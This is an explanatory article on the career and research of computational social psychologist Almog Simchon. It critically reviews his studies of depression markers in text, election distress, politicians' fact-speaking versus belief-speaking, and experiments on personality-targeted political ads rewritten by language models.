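# Almog Simchon: career, collaborators and research

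## Studies in Beer-Sheva and San Sebastián, and a doctorate on language and emotion

Almog Simchon is a computational social psychologist at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev (BGU) in Beer-Sheva, Israel, where he is a lecturer in the Department of Psychology and directs its Computational Social Psychology Lab. Researchers in this field use data-science tools, such as machine learning on large collections of text, to study social behaviour. His BGU staff page, *Dr. Almog Simchon*, which he maintains himself, lists his main subjects as political polarisation, misinformation and the influence of digital environments on belief.

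Simchon's work draws attention outside psychology mostly because he quantifies things people already argue about. He has asked whether Donald Trump's election made Americans depressed and whether politicians still appeal to evidence. More recently, he has tested political ads tailored to the reader's personality by a language model (an AI system trained on text that can produce or classify text). In a related paper, *You Are What You Read*, Sutton, Simchon and colleagues (2023) tried to infer Reddit users' personalities from what they read.

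### Training

Simchon described his education in a Ben-Gurion University (BGU) profile for its new faculty of 2023-2024. He took a bachelor's degree in psychology and cognitive sciences at BGU. For his master's, he studied the neurocognition of language (how the brain handles language) at the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language and the University of the Basque Country in San Sebastián, Spain. He returned to BGU for a doctorate in psychology, then took a postdoctoral post at the University of Bristol. He also mentions spending a few years in the media before deciding that journalism was not for him.

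He gives no years, but his papers and a news article provide rough dates. He was back in Beer-Sheva by June 2018, according to the address on Simchon and Gilead's *A Psychologically Informed Approach to CLPsych Shared Task 2018*. He was still a PhD student in May 2020, according to Medical Xpress' *Trump's election didn't cause a large increase in depression among US Democrats* (2020). In August 2021, *Beyond doubt in a dangerous world* (2021), by Simchon, Turkin and colleagues, listed him under the same affiliation as his BGU co-author.

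That co-author on all three papers was Michael Gilead, who headed BGU's Symbolic Cognition and Interaction Lab, where Simchon did his doctoral research. Other important figures from this period were Sharath Chandra Guntuku and Lyle Ungar, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had reviewed ways of detecting depression in social media posts, and Ran Hassin, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

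### Reading a state of mind from text

The simplest way to measure psychology in text is to count words. A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count has dozens of word lists, for categories such as family or negative emotion, and calculates how much of a text falls under each. Such counts have produced some fairly stable findings. In *Context is Important in Depressive Language*, Sharma and Sirts (2024) review earlier work and note that people with depression often use more first-person pronouns and negative emotion words than healthy people, and fewer positive emotion words. Software can now also label the verbs in a sentence, so passive verbs can be counted too.

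In a second approach, which needs less theory, researchers collect posts from people whose depression status they know and let an algorithm find the features that separate depressed people from healthy ones. Reece (2017) did this with 279,951 tweets. The resulting models could distinguish depressed from healthy content even when limited to posts from before a person's first diagnosis.

Both approaches have the same weakness, which is that the same word can mean different things. Sharma and Sirts found that the meaning and emotional intensity of the usual depression markers shift with the topic under discussion. A rise in gloomy words may therefore come from a change in mood or a change in topic, and after a large public event nearly everyone changes topic at once. People who go quiet when they feel bad also drop out of the data.

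Simchon and Gilead wrote their 2018 paper for a prediction task set by the organisers of CLPsych, a workshop for computational linguists and clinical psychologists. The organisers supplied essays in which British 11-year-olds imagined their lives at 25, from a study that began in 1958, together with each child's gender and socioeconomic status. Teams had to predict how the child's teacher had rated his or her adjustment at the time, and how much psychological distress the same person would report at 23, 33, 42 and 50.

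Simchon and Gilead based their features on hunches that had some grounding in psychology. They counted spelling errors, reasoning that attention problems are associated with later distress. They also counted the asterisks a typist had left where the handwriting was unreadable. Other features included words about English football clubs, words about Oxford and Cambridge, and the percentage of passive verbs. They then tried several kinds of model on about 9,000 essays and were slightly surprised to find that plain linear regression predicted best.

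The contest scored each entry by the ordinary correlation *r* between prediction and outcome, corrected for the fact that neither text measures nor distress questionnaires are perfectly reliable:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.77}}$$

The denominator is about 0.73, so the corrected figures are more than a third higher than the raw ones. On the official test, the model scored 0.52 for the teacher's overall rating and 0.39 for depression at age 11, but only 0.11 for anxiety. For adult distress, it scored 0.45 at age 23, 0.25 at 33 and 0.13 at 42. Age 50 was harder, because the training data contained no scores from that age. Simchon and Gilead extended the trend in their predictions for the three earlier ages and got 0.30, the best result of any team at age 50, though other teams did better overall.

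Without the correction, the correlation falls from 0.30 to about 0.22, which accounts for roughly 5% of the differences between people. That is remarkable 39 years after a school essay, but it is far too little to support conclusions about any one child. Some of it must also come from the gender and class information given to the model alongside the text.

### Passive voice and the sense of control

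The list included passive verbs because the two had unpublished results suggesting that people use more of them when they feel little control. Someone who does not feel in charge of events might tend to describe them without saying who caused them, as in "The ball was kicked." A much extended version of the results came out in 2023 as *A computational text analysis investigation of the relation between personal and linguistic agency*.

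In the first of its three studies, Simchon and Gilead reanalysed texts by 835 people from an earlier experiment. Other researchers had asked them to recall either having power over someone or being in someone else's power. The low-power group used 65% more passive verbs. Because the researchers had assigned people to the groups, the instruction evidently caused the difference. It is less clear that feeling powerless did, since people describing what someone else did to them have more reason to use the passive, whatever their mood.

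The second study covered 2.7 million Twitter users. Each additional passive verb in a user's average tweet was associated with 46% fewer followers, which the paper treats as a sign of lower social rank. This is a correlation, and follower counts also depend on factors such as the quality of a user's posts.

In the third study, they compared posts in Reddit's depression forum with posts from a random set of popular forums. They had preregistered the study (publicly recorded the hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting the data), but most posts contained no passive verbs, which made the planned statistics unsuitable. They switched to a model for counts and found 26% more passive voice in the depression forum. They then preregistered a repeat on older posts, where the difference was 42%.

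The researchers also repeated the comparison with forums that offer support on unemotional matters such as cooking and programming, because people use a depression forum to ask for help, and asking for help may have its own grammar. The depression forum had only 5% more passive voice than these support forums, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 10%, so most of the original gap may have little to do with depression. The old marker, self-reference, held up much better. Posts in the depression forum still contained nearly twice as many self-references as posts in the support forums.

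The measure is rough. A human rater's counts of sentences with no stated actor correlated at 0.70 with the software's count of passives in the essays, but only at 0.57 on Reddit and 0.54 on Twitter. The researchers also had no clinical information about the people posting, so they call the Reddit evidence more circumstantial than the rest. Witkowska, Beneda and colleagues (2026) have since supported the general idea. In *Semantic Agency Patterns Signal Depressive Experiences*, they studied Twitter and Reddit posts about the time after childbirth and found less agency in the language of people describing depressive experiences.

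### "Trump depression"

In *Political depression?* (2020), the best-known paper of the doctorate, Simchon, Guntuku and colleagues applied these methods to the United States as a whole to ask whether losing an election can make people clinically depressed. After the 2016 election, American newspapers had written of a "national nervous breakdown" among liberals, and some researchers had reported distress at pathological levels. Simchon told Medical Xpress that if any loss could cause clinical depression, it would be Hillary Clinton's.

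They first surveyed 507 Republicans and Democrats in May 2018 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents reported how down, depressed and hopeless they had felt in the year before the election, in the two weeks before it, and from the election until the day of the survey (Reynolds, 2020, *Liberal Americans' distress at 2016 election result shouldn't be labelled "depression"*). Democrats reported more depression after the election than before it, and Republicans reported less.

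The researchers then asked 481 new people the depression questions about the years 2015 to 2018, without mentioning the election. The difference between the parties disappeared. This is the neatest comparison in the paper, though the two surveys differed in more than the mention of Trump. The election was in November, so answers about "2016" mostly cover the months before it, and a few bad weeks afterward would hardly change them. Both surveys also relied on people's memories a year and a half after the election.

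The next study used tweets rather than people's memories. The team ran a machine-learning model, built to detect depression from social media posts, over 10,584,997 tweets from October and November 2016. Signs of depression among liberals rose after the vote on 8 November and returned to their earlier level by the 13th. Twitter moves fast, as Reynolds points out, and may be a poor place to look for slow or lasting changes. But the model was at least sensitive enough to detect a reaction in the first few days.

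Three further sources came closer to illness and treatment:

- Google searches for terms such as "depression symptoms" and "depression test" did not rise significantly.
- Antidepressant use in Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, changed between 2016 and 2017 in ways unrelated to whether a state leaned Democratic or Republican. These are figures for states, so they could easily hide a change among Democrats within them.
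- Gallup's daily surveys of hundreds of thousands of people recorded both politics and depression, and showed no increase among liberals. This is probably the strongest of the three, because it links the two in the same person.

People said the election had depressed them, but almost no other evidence supported this. The team mainly suggested that the answers were partly performative, since telling a pollster that Trump made you depressed also shows which side you are on. They also pointed to "concept creep", the habit of applying clinical words to ordinary unhappiness. Simchon was careful not to accuse anyone of lying. Speaking to Dolan (2020), in *Big data study indicates that America did not get more depressed because of Trump*, he read the mismatch as a sign that "people are more mentally resilient than they might think they are". Gilead thought some Democrats might even have found purpose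 in opposing the new president.

The wording of a question can change people's answers this much even when no one is performing. In *Why Are Liberals More Depressed*, Thompson describes later research in which conservatives rated their mental health far higher than liberals rated theirs, but the gap disappeared when the question was about mood. Liberals and conservatives may simply differ in how readily they use the label "depressed," as opposed to "in a bad mood."

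Simchon acknowledged that the data ran only to the end of 2017 and described populations, not individuals. He also noted that comparing Democrats with Republicans could miss smaller groups with more to lose. Search records from Microsoft's Bing suggest that this last concern was justified. Among more than a million users, Democrats did not increase their searches for depression, anxiety, therapy or medication after the election any more than Republicans did. People who searched in Spanish did search more for these topics, and the increase lasted. Their odds of searching for depression on a given day rose by about 32% relative to the change among English-language users. Many of them faced a real rather than symbolic loss, because they had reason to fear deportation for themselves or their relatives.

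It is doubtful that the finding carries over to later elections. Stavrova (2026) reports in *Trajectories of psychological outcomes during the 2024 U.S. presidential election* that research comparing winners and losers has produced mixed and sometimes contradictory results. Staloch (2023) reports in *Study suggests the 2020 election resulted in increased anxiety and depression* that Americans reported more anxiety and depression as the 2020 vote approached, before anyone had lost. In *Election and Subjective Well-Being*, Kim, Kim and Rho (2025) used a large government health survey and found that well-being fell sharply and persistently after the 2024 election, with the drop concentrated among women, non-white, urban and more educated people.

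Shepherd and Albertson (2026) measured the size of the effect with the same survey, which asks on how many of the past 30 days a person's mental health was "not good". The 2020 election added just under 0.2 days and the 2024 election just under 0.5, with nearly a full day among likely supporters of the losing side. The question does not mention politics, so performance is a weak explanation for the increase. These changes are small but not negligible, though a bad day is not clinical depression.

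Simchon still seems to hold the broader conclusion. When asked for an insight from his research, he said in his Ben-Gurion University profile that elections and political crises affect daily life less than one would think. He considers this good for the individual but "a disaster for society", presumably because people who can carry on as usual have less reason to act.

### Threats and certainty

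*Beyond doubt in a dangerous world* moved from elections to how people talk when they hear that their lives may be at risk. According to appraisal theory, threats make people anxious and unsure, so they should express more doubt. A rival theory holds that people compensate by clinging harder to their beliefs, so they should sound more certain.

Simchon, Turkin and colleagues measured the language of certainty in more than 3.2 million tweets. One study covered the 15 major terrorist attacks and school shootings between 2016 and 2018, and the other covered the COVID-19 pandemic. Expressed certainty rose after both the intentional violence and the natural threat, as the compensation account predicts.

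A later study supports half of this. *Tweeting Under Uncertainty* (Vives, de Bruin and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 20 million tweets using a list of 297 words that express uncertainty. During the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, uncertain language fell by more than 20% while moral outrage rose by almost 60%, which fits Simchon's results for shootings and terrorism. In the first months of the pandemic, however, uncertain language rose steeply, and the word "uncertainty" and its variants became seven times as common.

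The two pandemic findings could both be true. Words of certainty and words of doubt can both become more frequent, in different people or even in the same tweet. Someone who tweets about "economic uncertainty" may also be perfectly sure of what they are saying, but a word list would still count the phrase as a sign of doubt. Vives and colleagues suspect that anger is the deciding factor. An attack has a culprit, and people who are angry at one tend to feel sure of themselves, whereas a virus in its first weeks mostly leaves them afraid. That would explain the finding about the Capitol attack, but not the rise in certainty that Simchon's team found during COVID-19.

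## Postdoctoral work in Bristol: how politicians talk about truth

Simchon moved to Bristol in 2021, probably in early autumn. By 5 November an "Almog" was presenting to his new research group, according to TeDCog's log of past meetings. He stayed about two years before returning to BGU.

The Technology, Democracy and Cognition Group (TeDCog) studies how online technology interacts with human thinking and what this means for democracy. Its head, the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky, was Simchon's postdoctoral mentor. Lewandowsky's interests include how corrections of false information affect memory and why people reject well-established science, according to the University of Potsdam's *Prof. Stephan Lewandowsky, PhD*. Simchon also seems to have helped run the group. He shared a session on the lab handbook in November 2021, and the handbook's welcome page is on his account at HackMD,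 a collaborative writing site.

Lewandowsky also led PRODEMINFO, a European Research Council project on how people understand truth. It ran from October 2021 to September 2026 and involved Bristol and universities in Konstanz, Potsdam and, earlier, Graz (PRODEMINFO's *Protecting the Democratic Information Space in Europe*). The EU's research database lists at least nine of Simchon's papers among the project's results (CORDIS's *Protecting the Democratic Information Space in Europe*).

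The project may not have paid him, since the council did not fully fund everyone on the team. In a 2022 preprint of their best-known paper on politicians, *From Alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues thank the Templeton Foundation's "Honesty Project" for part of the money and name only Lewandowsky and David García as beneficiaries of PRODEMINFO.

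### Trolls and polarised language

Simchon's first big paper with a Bristol address, *Troll and divide* (2022), drew largely on his old lab in Beer-Sheva, which supplied the Twitter database. He led the work, and his co-authors were the American psychologists William Brady and Jay Van Bavel. The only funding they acknowledge is a Templeton grant to Van Bavel. The paper tests whether trolls, here meaning accounts linked to foreign governments, use more divisive language than ordinary Americans.

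They first needed a way to measure divisive language. They took tweets on three contentious topics from 2015 and separated those that people had shared only within their own political camp from those that had reached someone on the other side. They listed words typical of the one-sided tweets and pruned the list by hand. They then used text embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings) to add related words, and pruned again. The final list has 205 words, including "corruption", "kill", "lie" and "stupid". A text's score is the percentage of its words that appear on the list.

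In tweets the team had held back for testing, listed words made up 6.7% of the one-sided tweets and 4.4% of the others. The gap was smaller for tweets about Black Lives Matter, at 5.5% against 4.8%. Early in the pandemic, the daily score of tweets about the virus correlated at 0.45 with the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' concern in opinion polls.

The Reddit test is less convincing, because much of what the list detects may simply be talk about politics. Political forums scored about 2.5% and a random set of popular forums scored 1.0%, but a forum devoted to factual, respectful political discussion scored 2.2%.

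This matters for the main result, in which Russian trolls scored 2.4% and a random sample of Americans 1.5%, because trolls talk about politics more than most people do. The researchers therefore also compared left- and right-wing Russian trolls with Americans who had used the same hashtags in the same period. The gap grew, with the trolls at 5.2% and the Americans at 2.9%, which is the best evidence in the paper that the trolls' language really was more divisive.

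Iranian and Venezuelan trolls also scored higher than Americans, though the Venezuelan difference was tiny. Russian and Venezuelan trolls used more polarised language over time, while Iranian trolls used less. Ordinary Americans showed no clear change between late 2016 and the end of 2019.

Each additional polarised word in a Russian troll's tweet was associated with 72% more retweets, or 61% more after adjusting for follower count. For politically engaged Americans the figure was 39%, and for a random sample there was no significant relationship. Simchon and colleagues interpret this as a sign that such language adds to polarisation, but retweets don't show whether a message changed anyone's mind. They also cite a study that followed more than 1,200 American Twitter users for a month in 2017, in which few users interacted with Russian trolls and those who did showed no change in partisan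 attitudes.

### The news sites politicians share

With Lewandowsky, Simchon moved from studying trolls to studying elected politicians. He co-authored the papers from this work but did not lead them. The rest of the core team were Jana Lasser, Segun Aroyehun and David García, who worked in Graz and later partly in Konstanz, and Fabio Carrella in Bristol.

Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues (2022), in *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites*, collected 3.4 million tweets that American, German and British legislators posted between January 2016 and March 2022. They looked up the links in these tweets in NewsGuard, a commercial database in which fact-checkers score news sites from 0 to 100. Sites below 60 count as untrustworthy.

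| Country | Main conservative party: links to untrustworthy sites | Main centre-left party: links to untrustworthy sites |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Republicans, 3.86% | Democrats, 0.43% |
| Germany | CDU/CSU, 0.18% | SPD, 0.03% |
| United Kingdom | Conservatives, 0.25% | Labour, 0.05% |

The Republican share more than doubled, from 2.4% in 2016-2018 to 5.5% in 2020-2022, while the Democratic share stayed at 0.4%. The researchers call this "a uniquely American dilemma", but only the increase was unique to the US. Germany's far-right AfD had a higher share than the Republicans in both periods, though its share fell from 8.3% to 6.4%.

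NewsGuard's ratings are an imperfect measure because they apply to whole sites, and a poor site can carry a true story. The database also covered fewer than half of the American links and only 145 German-language sites. To check the American result, the team compiled a second list of ratings from academic and fact-checking sources. The Republican share was higher on this list, but it again about doubled, from 5.9% to 11.3%.

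### Two ways of being honest

Many voters put up with this. In 2018 about three quarters of Republicans told pollsters that Donald Trump was honest, although the *Washington Post* eventually counted more than 30,000 false or misleading claims during his presidency. Ignorance alone does not explain why, because in experiments, correcting Trump's false claims weakened people's belief in those claims but did not change their feelings about him or their voting intentions.

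Lewandowsky, García, Simchon and Carrella addressed this puzzle in *When liars are considered honest* (2024). In *Different honesty conceptions align across US politicians' tweets and public replies* (2025), Carrella, Aroyehun and colleagues explain that people who feel the political system does not represent them may see an open liar as an authentic champion, because he breaks the rules of an establishment they reject. They judge his honesty by whether he speaks his mind.

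On this view, there are two ways of being honest. Fact-speaking means sticking to evidence, and belief-speaking means sincerely saying what one feels and believes. Neither guarantees the truth. A politician can state a correct belief based only on intuition, or use the language of evidence to say something false.

### How a text gets its score

*From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (Lasser, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2023) starts with word lists for finding the two styles in real speech. The team wrote down words typical of each style and used software to find related ones. About 50 people then rated the 98 candidates. The team dropped 24 words and moved 13 to the opposite list, which left 37 on each. The fact-speaking list includes "evidence", "examine" and "proof", and the belief-speaking list includes "feel", "opinion" and "obviously".

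They did not simply count these words, as Simchon had done with the polarisation list. They turned every word into a text embedding and averaged the embeddings on each list, which gave one set of numbers for fact-speaking, $\mathbf{f}$, and one for belief-speaking, $\mathbf{b}$. They averaged the words of each tweet in the same way to get $\mathbf{t}$. The raw fact-speaking score is the cosine similarity between the two:

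$$D_f = \frac{\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{f}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert}$$

This score runs from −1 to 1, and belief-speaking is calculated the same way with $\mathbf{b}$. Longer tweets tend to score higher on both, and Twitter doubled its character limit in 2017, so the team subtracted from each tweet's score the score expected for its length.

In a simplified example, each embedding has two numbers instead of the actual 300. An invented tweet, "Auditors examined the records and found no errors," is at (1, 0), the fact-speaking list is at (4, 3) and the belief-speaking list is at (3, 4).

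1. The cosine similarities are 4/5 = 0.8 for fact-speaking and 3/5 = 0.6 for belief-speaking.
2. If tweets of this length usually score 0.65 on both, the corrected scores are 0.15 and −0.05.
3. For the later study of replies, the researchers combined the two into one number. They divided each corrected score by its typical spread (its standard deviation) and subtracted belief from fact. If the spread is 0.1 for both, the result is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2, which is clearly fact-speaking.

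"I feel in my heart that the auditors are wrong" would get a negative score. But "Auditors examined the evidence and proved the moon is hollow" would probably score as fact-speaking, because the method measures style rather than accuracy. Averaging also discards word order.

Human raters mostly agreed with the scores. Given one tweet that most raters called belief-speaking and one that they did not, the score would rank the pair correctly about 82% of the time. The figure for fact-speaking was 77%. The team had picked these tweets from the extremes, so ordinary tweets are probably harder to rank correctly. Among *New York Times* articles, science scored highest on fact-speaking and opinion highest on belief-speaking, as expected, but political news unexpectedly scored lower on fact-speaking than opinion pieces did.

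### Belief-speaking and poor sources

Lasser and colleagues applied the method to about 3.9 million tweets by members of Congress from 2011 to 2022. Between the first years and the last, belief-speaking rose by about 0.85 standard deviations in both parties, especially after the 2016 election. Fact-speaking also rose, by 0.75 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.67 among Republicans. The team suggests that arguments about "fake news" may have encouraged both.

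The main finding is that the more belief-speaking a Republican's tweet contained, the lower the NewsGuard score of the site it linked to. The abstract gives the drop as 12.8 points for a 10% increase in belief-speaking, but that looks ten times too large. In the regression table, the coefficient is −0.128 for a full unit of similarity, with NewsGuard scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An increase of 0.1 therefore goes with a drop of about 1.3 points out of 100. The average Republican's belief-speaking score rose by only about 0.05 over the whole period.

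Fact-speaking was associated with better sources in both parties, but an increase of 0.1 corresponded to ratings only about 1.1 points higher for Republicans and 0.2 points higher for Democrats, according to the same table. Belief-speaking had no clear association with the quality of the sites Democrats shared. Even in tweets with average scores on both styles, Republicans' links rated about seven points lower than Democrats', so belief-speaking can explain only a small part of the gap between the parties.

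The relationship was stronger in the linked articles themselves. Across 261,765 articles, an increase of 0.1 in belief-speaking was associated with a drop of about six points for those that Republicans shared. Low-quality news sites may simply publish more opinionated prose.

The word lists are also open to doubt. For example, "virtually" counts towards belief-speaking, and politicians had a new reason to use it in 2020, as their meetings moved online. The team repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out seven randomly chosen words from a list. The estimates varied by about 20%, but for Republicans they never changed direction or lost significance. Other embeddings gave similar results. The second list of site ratings did too, except that belief-speaking was then associated with lower-quality sources among Democrats as well.

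None of this shows that belief-speaking leads politicians to share bad sources. Hostility towards Democrats could produce both, and the team's own analysis tends to support an explanation of this kind. In the preprint, the team wrote that the spread of misinformation was partly "driven" by a different understanding of honesty. In the published version, they say only that the two are "linked" and that the study cannot support causal conclusions.

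They could not test the larger argument about voters either, because they had no data on how honest people thought these politicians were. Their closest test found that the quality of the links Republican politicians shared in a state was unrelated to Trump's share of the vote there in 2020. This is weak evidence, because few voters choose a president based on their senator's tweets.

### Replies to politicians

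Carrella and colleagues asked whether the public adopts a politician's style. They scored 97,510 replies to 10,164 tweets by 728 members of Congress, posted between 2016 and March 2022. Replies tended to match the style of the tweet, whether fact-speaking or belief-speaking. The relationship was weak and could be explained by each style attracting its own audience. But the team also found 2,105 people who had replied to both kinds of tweet from the same politician, and they shifted their style to match by about 0.27 standard deviations.

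They then ran a preregistered experiment with 394 Americans. The language model Claude wrote fictional political tweets on ten topics, with a fact-speaking and a belief-speaking version of each, and participants replied to a version chosen at random. They again matched the tweet's style, this time with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations. Because the choice was random, the tweet's wording must have caused the difference.

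The researchers call this a "contagion" of honesty conceptions, which may be too strong. Anyone who replies to a tweet about evidence is likely to use the word "evidence", even to say there is none. The score cannot distinguish a change in how someone thinks about honesty from repetition of the tweet's wording.

The team also measured hostility in the replies, using the part of the polarisation list from *Troll and divide* that captures affective polarisation (dislike of people who support the opposing political side). On Twitter, fact-speaking tweets drew slightly less hostile replies. This effect disappeared in the experiment, where the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Advising politicians to cite more evidence to calm their followers would therefore be premature.

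### A century and a half of speeches

Twitter covers little more than a decade, but in *Computational analysis of US congressional speeches*, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied speeches in Congress from 1879 to 2022. They placed the speeches on a continuum from evidence to intuition and found that evidence-based language had declined since the mid-1970s. Over the same period, Congress became less productive and more polarised, and income inequality rose, as they had already reported in a preprint (Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues, 2024).

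Although fact-speaking increased on Twitter, belief-speaking rose somewhat more in both parties, so the balance between them moved in the same direction as in the speeches.

The correlations with polarisation, productivity and inequality are harder to interpret. Many things in American life have steadily risen or fallen since the 1970s, and any two of them will correlate even if they are unrelated. Words also change meaning over 143 years, so a modern word list may miss terms that a speaker in 1880 used to appeal to evidence. This is a bigger problem for comparisons with the nineteenth century than for the decline since the 1970s, when the language of Congress was already close to today's.

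## Experiments with personality-targeted political ads, 2023 to 2025

While helping Lewandowsky's group study how politicians write, Simchon also led research on political ads tailored to the reader's personality. He worked mainly with Matthew Edwards and Adam Sutton, both computer scientists at Bristol. Such ads are a form of microtargeting, which means showing people different messages according to their known or inferred personal characteristics. Microtargeting became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and boasted that it could sway voters by exploiting their psychological weaknesses. The firm, which closed in 2018, had probably exaggerated its abilities, but it was still unclear whether such targeting could work.

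### Inferring personality from what people read

The work began as an attempt to defend people against targeted political ads. If software could recognise text that appeals to a certain personality, it could also warn people when an ad suited them suspiciously well. In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) trained such software on four Reddit forums where people post short stories and others comment, because someone who comments on a story has presumably read it.

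The researchers first collected comments from 1,105 users who had consented and filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They then trained a language model called BERT to predict the questionnaire scores from the comments. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.33 on average, and at 0.39 for openness to experience, a preference for novelty and self-examination over the familiar.

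The researchers then used this model to estimate the personalities of 10,050 other users, and paired each user with one story they had commented on favourably. They used these pairs to build a new model that predicts a reader's personality from the story alone. Its predictions correlated with the estimates at only 0.13. For 939 of the original volunteers, the average correlation between its predictions and their questionnaire scores was 0.05, and only the correlations for openness (0.10) and neuroticism (0.11) were clearly above zero.

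A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the differences between people. In their 2025 slides, *The Microtargeting Manipulation Machine*, Lewandowsky, Carrella and colleagues defend effects of this size by pointing out that antihistamines relieve a runny nose about as reliably (a correlation of 0.11). That defence is fair when millions of people take the drug or see the ad, but it is weaker for a warning tool, which has to be right about each individual reader.

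The model was more useful for scoring texts. The team collected over 1,500 political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK between December 2019 and December 2021, and used the model to score each for its appeal to open people. Fifty human judges gave clearly higher openness ratings to ads from the top tenth than to ads from the bottom tenth. Although the model was trained on fiction, its scores evidently reflected something that people recognise as openness. The ratings did not show whether open people find such ads more convincing.

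### Ads that fit the reader

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, studied personality-targeted political ads in four experiments with British participants. Everyone saw ten ads in Facebook's format, rated each ad from 1 to 5 on six statements, and then answered 12 questions about their openness. The ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, meaning how persuasive people say a message is.

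Two experiments used real ads, and the other two used ads rewritten by GPT-3 and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers gave the models a definition of openness and asked them to rephrase each ad for people high or low in openness. They kept the ten pairs from each model whose two versions differed most in openness score, and showed each participant one randomly chosen version of each ad.

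One original ad read, "Vaccines should be available to everyone, everywhere. Tell Boris Johnson to take action." The version for open people invited them to "experience the extraordinary" and join a global movement. The version for less open people told them to protect their families and "take the traditional approach".

For each person *i* and ad *j*, the researchers calculated a matching score:

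$$\text{Matching}_{ij} = |z(\text{Openness}_i) - z(\text{Openness}_j)|$$

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Despite its name, the score measures mismatch, so zero is a perfect match. For a reader one standard deviation above the average (*z* = 1), an ad at 0.8 scores 0.2 and an ad at −1 scores 2. If each unit of mismatch lowers the rating by 0.08 points, the better-fitting ad is rated about 0.14 points higher (0.08 × 1.8) on the five-point scale, other things being equal.

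| Ads | Participants | Change in rating per unit of mismatch | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Facebook ads | 440 | −0.07 | −0.09 to −0.05 |
| Real Facebook ads, repeated | 803 | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.07 |
| Rewritten by GPT-3 | 803 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.0003 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 804 | −0.03 | −0.04 to −0.02 |

The GPT-3 result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The researchers note that ChatGPT was the more powerful model, but they also gave it a different prompt, which asked it to make the ads slightly more persuasive to the target group. Across all the ads it rewrote, ChatGPT's high- and low-openness versions differed by about half a standard deviation in openness score. GPT-3's differed by only 0.07 standard deviations, so it may hardly have tailored the ads.

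The fall from 0.08 for real ads to 0.03 for ChatGPT's is more informative. The real ads promoted different causes, and personality is related to political views, so some participants may simply have preferred ads for causes they already supported. The ChatGPT experiment largely avoided this problem by using two versions of the same ad, which makes it the better test of tailoring. It did not avoid the problem completely, because the original vaccine ad campaigned for worldwide access to vaccines, whereas the low-openness version told people to get vaccinated themselves.

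### From ratings to votes

Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are small but argue that they add up. They simulated 100,000 responses and treated the midpoint of the scale, 3, as the line between unpersuaded and persuaded. In the simulation, going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people, and going from the worst match to the best persuaded 11,405 more. Since fractions of a percentage point often decide elections, they conclude that such shifts could matter.

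This estimate depends on strong assumptions. Someone who moves from just below 3 to just above it has barely changed their opinion of the ad, let alone their vote. The campaign would also need to know everyone's openness and have a perfectly fitting ad for each person, while its rivals did nothing similar. The figure of 2,490 is about what the effect for real Facebook ads would produce, but the ChatGPT effect gives only about 1,000 by a rough calculation.

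The reliance on ratings is the most serious limitation. The researchers reply that clicks are a good measure for selling products, but that they were studying whether people endorse ideas, where self-reports have a strong record. They cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. Critics answer that a correlation across people does not show that the higher-rated message changes more minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* similarly notes that making people view a message more favourably does not necessarily change their attitudes. In their later paper on warnings, Simchon and his co-authors point to research on anti-vaping ads, in which the ads people found more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. That supports using ratings to look for large differences between messages,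 but gives little support for estimating votes from a difference of a few hundredths of a point.

Each experiment also covered only one trait and ten ads. The statistical model accounted for some ads being more popular than others, but not for matching having a larger effect with some ads than with others. The narrow confidence intervals are therefore weak evidence of how well matching would work with ten other ads.

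The paper is also inconsistent about preregistration. It lists the ChatGPT experiment, study 2b, among the preregistered studies and then states that it was not preregistered. The first mention is probably a slip for study 1b. The researchers originally planned to sort ads into high and low openness but switched to a continuous score, which uses more of the information. They report that the planned analyses showed "overall convergence" with the new one, but the switch still matters for a result as close to the threshold as GPT-3's.

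### Warning people about targeted ads

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested the warning proposed in the 2023 paper. An underpowered pilot with 565 people had found no significant effect. For the three main experiments, they recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, so that it was clear which ads suited each person.

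Each participant rated 15 real Facebook ads, ten that suited their personality and five that did not. A popup covered five of the ten that suited them, chosen at random, until the participant closed it. In its final wording, the popup warned that the ad appeared to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and was probably a result of psychological microtargeting.

| Participants | Mean rating: non-targeted ads | Mean rating: targeted ads with popup | Mean rating: targeted ads without popup |
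|---|---|---|---|
| 666 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 432 | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 669 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

In the regressions, the warning popup lowered ratings by 0.03, 0.03 and 0.06 points, and only the last decrease was statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). Without a popup, targeted ads were rated 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than non-targeted ones, so most of their advantage remained when the warning appeared.

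The researchers call the popup's effect practically equivalent to zero, based on tests they had not preregistered that treat any difference below 0.126 points as negligible. That threshold is too high, because the whole advantage of targeting in the second experiment was 0.149 points. A popup that removed most of that advantage could still have counted as negligible. Averaged over the three experiments, the popup removed a little under a quarter of the advantage, which is a weak effect but perhaps not a negligible one.

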